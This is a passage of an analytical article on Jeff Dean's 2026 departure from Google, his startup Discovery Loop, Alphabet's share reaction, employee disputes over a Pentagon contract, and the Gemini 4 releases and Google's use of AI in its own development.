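Alphabet's investment gives it a share of any success Discovery Loop has, but neither side has published the amount invested. The cloud agreement sends some of Discovery Loop's spending back to Google, though the amount is small by Google's standards. Google Cloud had revenue of $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $99 billion a year at that rate, according to *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职* (李, 2026), a Chinese version of a CNBC report. If Discovery Loop spent all of the $1.2 billion it has raised on Google's computers in one year, that would add about 1% to Google Cloud's annual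 revenue.

The joint research could matter more, because it is the only one of the three ties that gives Google's engineers a chance to keep working with Dean and Ghemawat on the kind of software they are best at. Pichai didn't say how much time the two companies would spend on it or who would own the results. Dean now has to put his own company first, and he and Ghemawat can no longer join an internal project whenever it runs into trouble.

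Google also kept everything the two engineers had built. Other engineers maintain Bigtable, Spanner and Pathways, which run on Google's machines, and the TPU had its own designers from the start. Google had replaced parts of this work while Dean was still there, such as when it moved from MapReduce to Flume. The two engineers' knowledge of why the systems work as they do, and their skill in designing new ones, are harder to replace.

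### The fall in the share price

Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 5 August. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) put the decline at slightly over 4%, and Fortune (2026) at around 5%. The figures probably differ because they were taken at different times of day, since 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* gives 5% as the largest drop during trading.

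Investors learned about Hassabis and Dean on the same day, so it's impossible to tell from Alphabet's share price how much each departure worried them. A 4% fall could mean that each piece of news lowered the price by 2%, or that Hassabis's move lowered it by 5% and investors were mildly pleased about Google's stake in a new company. If Google had announced the changes a week apart, analysts could have compared Alphabet's shares with the rest of the market on each day.

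Investors who already feared that Gemini was in trouble may also have taken the change of leadership as confirmation. In July, a report that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late had pushed the shares down by up to 3.2% without anyone leaving.

### A serious loss or an orderly change

Several former Google employees thought the company had suffered a serious loss. Peter J. Liu wrote in a post he later deleted that "the Gemini leadership left" and that more people would follow. Rohan Anil, once a distinguished engineer at Google, wrote that it was "so over" for the company. Both men know Google well, but they posted within hours of the news, and Anil had co-founded another AI company.

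The DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan were also unhappy, but mostly for other reasons. One said many colleagues were upset about Hassabis's exit and about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. They blamed the delays on Google's neglect of programming, which happened while Dean was a co-lead. Their complaints are evidence of low morale, but not of how much the lab would miss Dean.

Google's spokesperson called Dean's exit an amicable parting, according to 李, and the company said his departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing the new role.

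That account fits Hassabis better than Dean. Hassabis's successor had been doing much of the job for more than a year, but Google had no such replacement ready for its chief scientist, and Dean had told Wired that the idea for his company was only weeks old. In his message, Pichai named only Dean and Ghemawat as leaving, although Constantin noticed that Discovery Loop's website already listed Vinyals and Le as founders too. Most staff learned of the reshuffle only as it became public.

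The best evidence of a specific loss is Cai's report that some of the leaders who left had let their staff do research that wasn't directly about training Gemini, which was rare at the lab by then. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects. Cai doesn't name the leaders, so it isn't certain that Dean's own staff had this freedom. If Google moved these researchers to Gemini, it might improve its current models but lose ideas it would need later. Dean's work on neural networks had begun as a side project in 2011, when few of Google's products used them.

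### Dean and the Pentagon contract

Some employees had also looked to Dean for help with an ethical question. In April 2026, Google signed an agreement letting the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

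In 2018, the year Dean became Google's head of AI, its employees protested against Project Maven, an earlier defence contract. The company then pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed agreements similar to Google's, while Anthropic refused to drop its own restrictions.

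Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June because of the contract. In a public post, he described trying for months to change the company's position from inside, without success, including by seeking Dean's support. Nolan reports the appeal to Dean but does not say how he answered.

Turner's choice suggests he thought Dean had influence and might be sympathetic, but it doesn't show that Dean opposed the contract. A chief scientist advises on technology and has no authority to cancel a sale, so Dean could at most have tried to persuade Pichai. The agreement stayed in force, and nothing ties the dispute to Dean's decision to leave.

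The August changes affected the employees who opposed the contract. London staff had started a union campaign in May, partly because of the contract, and some feared that managers in California would be harder to negotiate with. Within a day, they lost Hassabis as the head of their lab and Dean as a senior engineer they could appeal to. Google said it would continue to negotiate in good faith.

### Gemini 4

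Gemini 4 was the first real test of Google's new leadership. In late July, 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) predicted a launch in November or December, based on the dates of earlier models, but Google announced the first version, Argon, on 30 September in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | Pichai tells investors that Google is training Gemini 4 |
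| 5 and 6 August | Google announces the new leadership, and Dean leaves |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | Argon becomes generally available |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Mid-November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon |

Google released the four models within seven weeks, counting from the announcement of Argon, as 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) did. The period is just over five weeks if counted from 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to all developers. These quick releases followed a summer in which Google had repeatedly postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro.

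Google's models were also competitive again. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports Google's claim that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which tests models on work in finance, law, tax and programming. In August, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis had placed Google's best model behind those of at least five other companies. In late October, Artificial Analysis called Carbon "the new #1". Because Artificial Analysis is independent, its ranking is the stronger evidence that Google had caught up.

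Google had also worked on its main weakness. It reported that engineers who used Argon submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and undid nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome browser team used the model to reorganise a folder of about 6 million lines of code, and finished months of work in weeks. These examples all come from Google, which had a commercial interest in promoting the model.

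After Neon's release, developers were spending more on Google's models than on OpenAI's through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. This is a good sign of interest among programmers who compare models and switch easily, but the comparison excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI. Google was also selling Argon at half price until the end of November.

### Two accounts of Google's pace

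Google explained its progress differently in October and November. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI development. Google's internal measure of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

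In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Google was using AI to help build better AI. According to the safety report on Argon, the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

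Both accounts could be true. The October account covers work up to Argon, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more releases. AI tools can also contribute a lot without raising the overall rate of progress, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu also had reasons to stress the tools' contribution, since Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been pushing resources towards AI self-improvement for months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were working on it too.

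Neither account attributes anything to Dean's departure, and its effects would be hard to detect in such figures. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Extra computing power on that scale could hide the loss of several excellent engineers, and a shortage of it could make a well-led lab look bad.

### Why Gemini 4 can't settle the question

Gemini 4 was already in training when Dean left. In July Google called it the company's "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Before it starts, engineers choose the network's size and design, prepare the data and set up the chips and software. They did this for Gemini 4 while Dean and Vinyals were still co-leads. Google announced Argon only eight weeks after the two left.

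They therefore deserve some credit for the model's success, though nobody outside Google can say how much. The later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks such as programming, probably continued after they left. Google's improvement at coding may be due more to the people who finished the work and to the decision to give it more resources. If Dean gets credit for Gemini 4, he also deserves some blame for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The same applies to Kavukcuoglu, who supervised both.

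The three later models don't add much evidence. Google may have derived them from the same base as Argon, and even Neon came out only 15 weeks after the reorganisation.

Google completed and released a leading model in the autumn without Dean, Vinyals or Shazeer, which counts against the prediction that the company was finished. The release doesn't show whether Google can plan the next generation equally well, or whether Gemini 4 would have been better if the three had stayed. A model that Google designs from the start under Kavukcuoglu alone will be a better test, although its engineers will still train it on TPUs, using software that Dean helped build.
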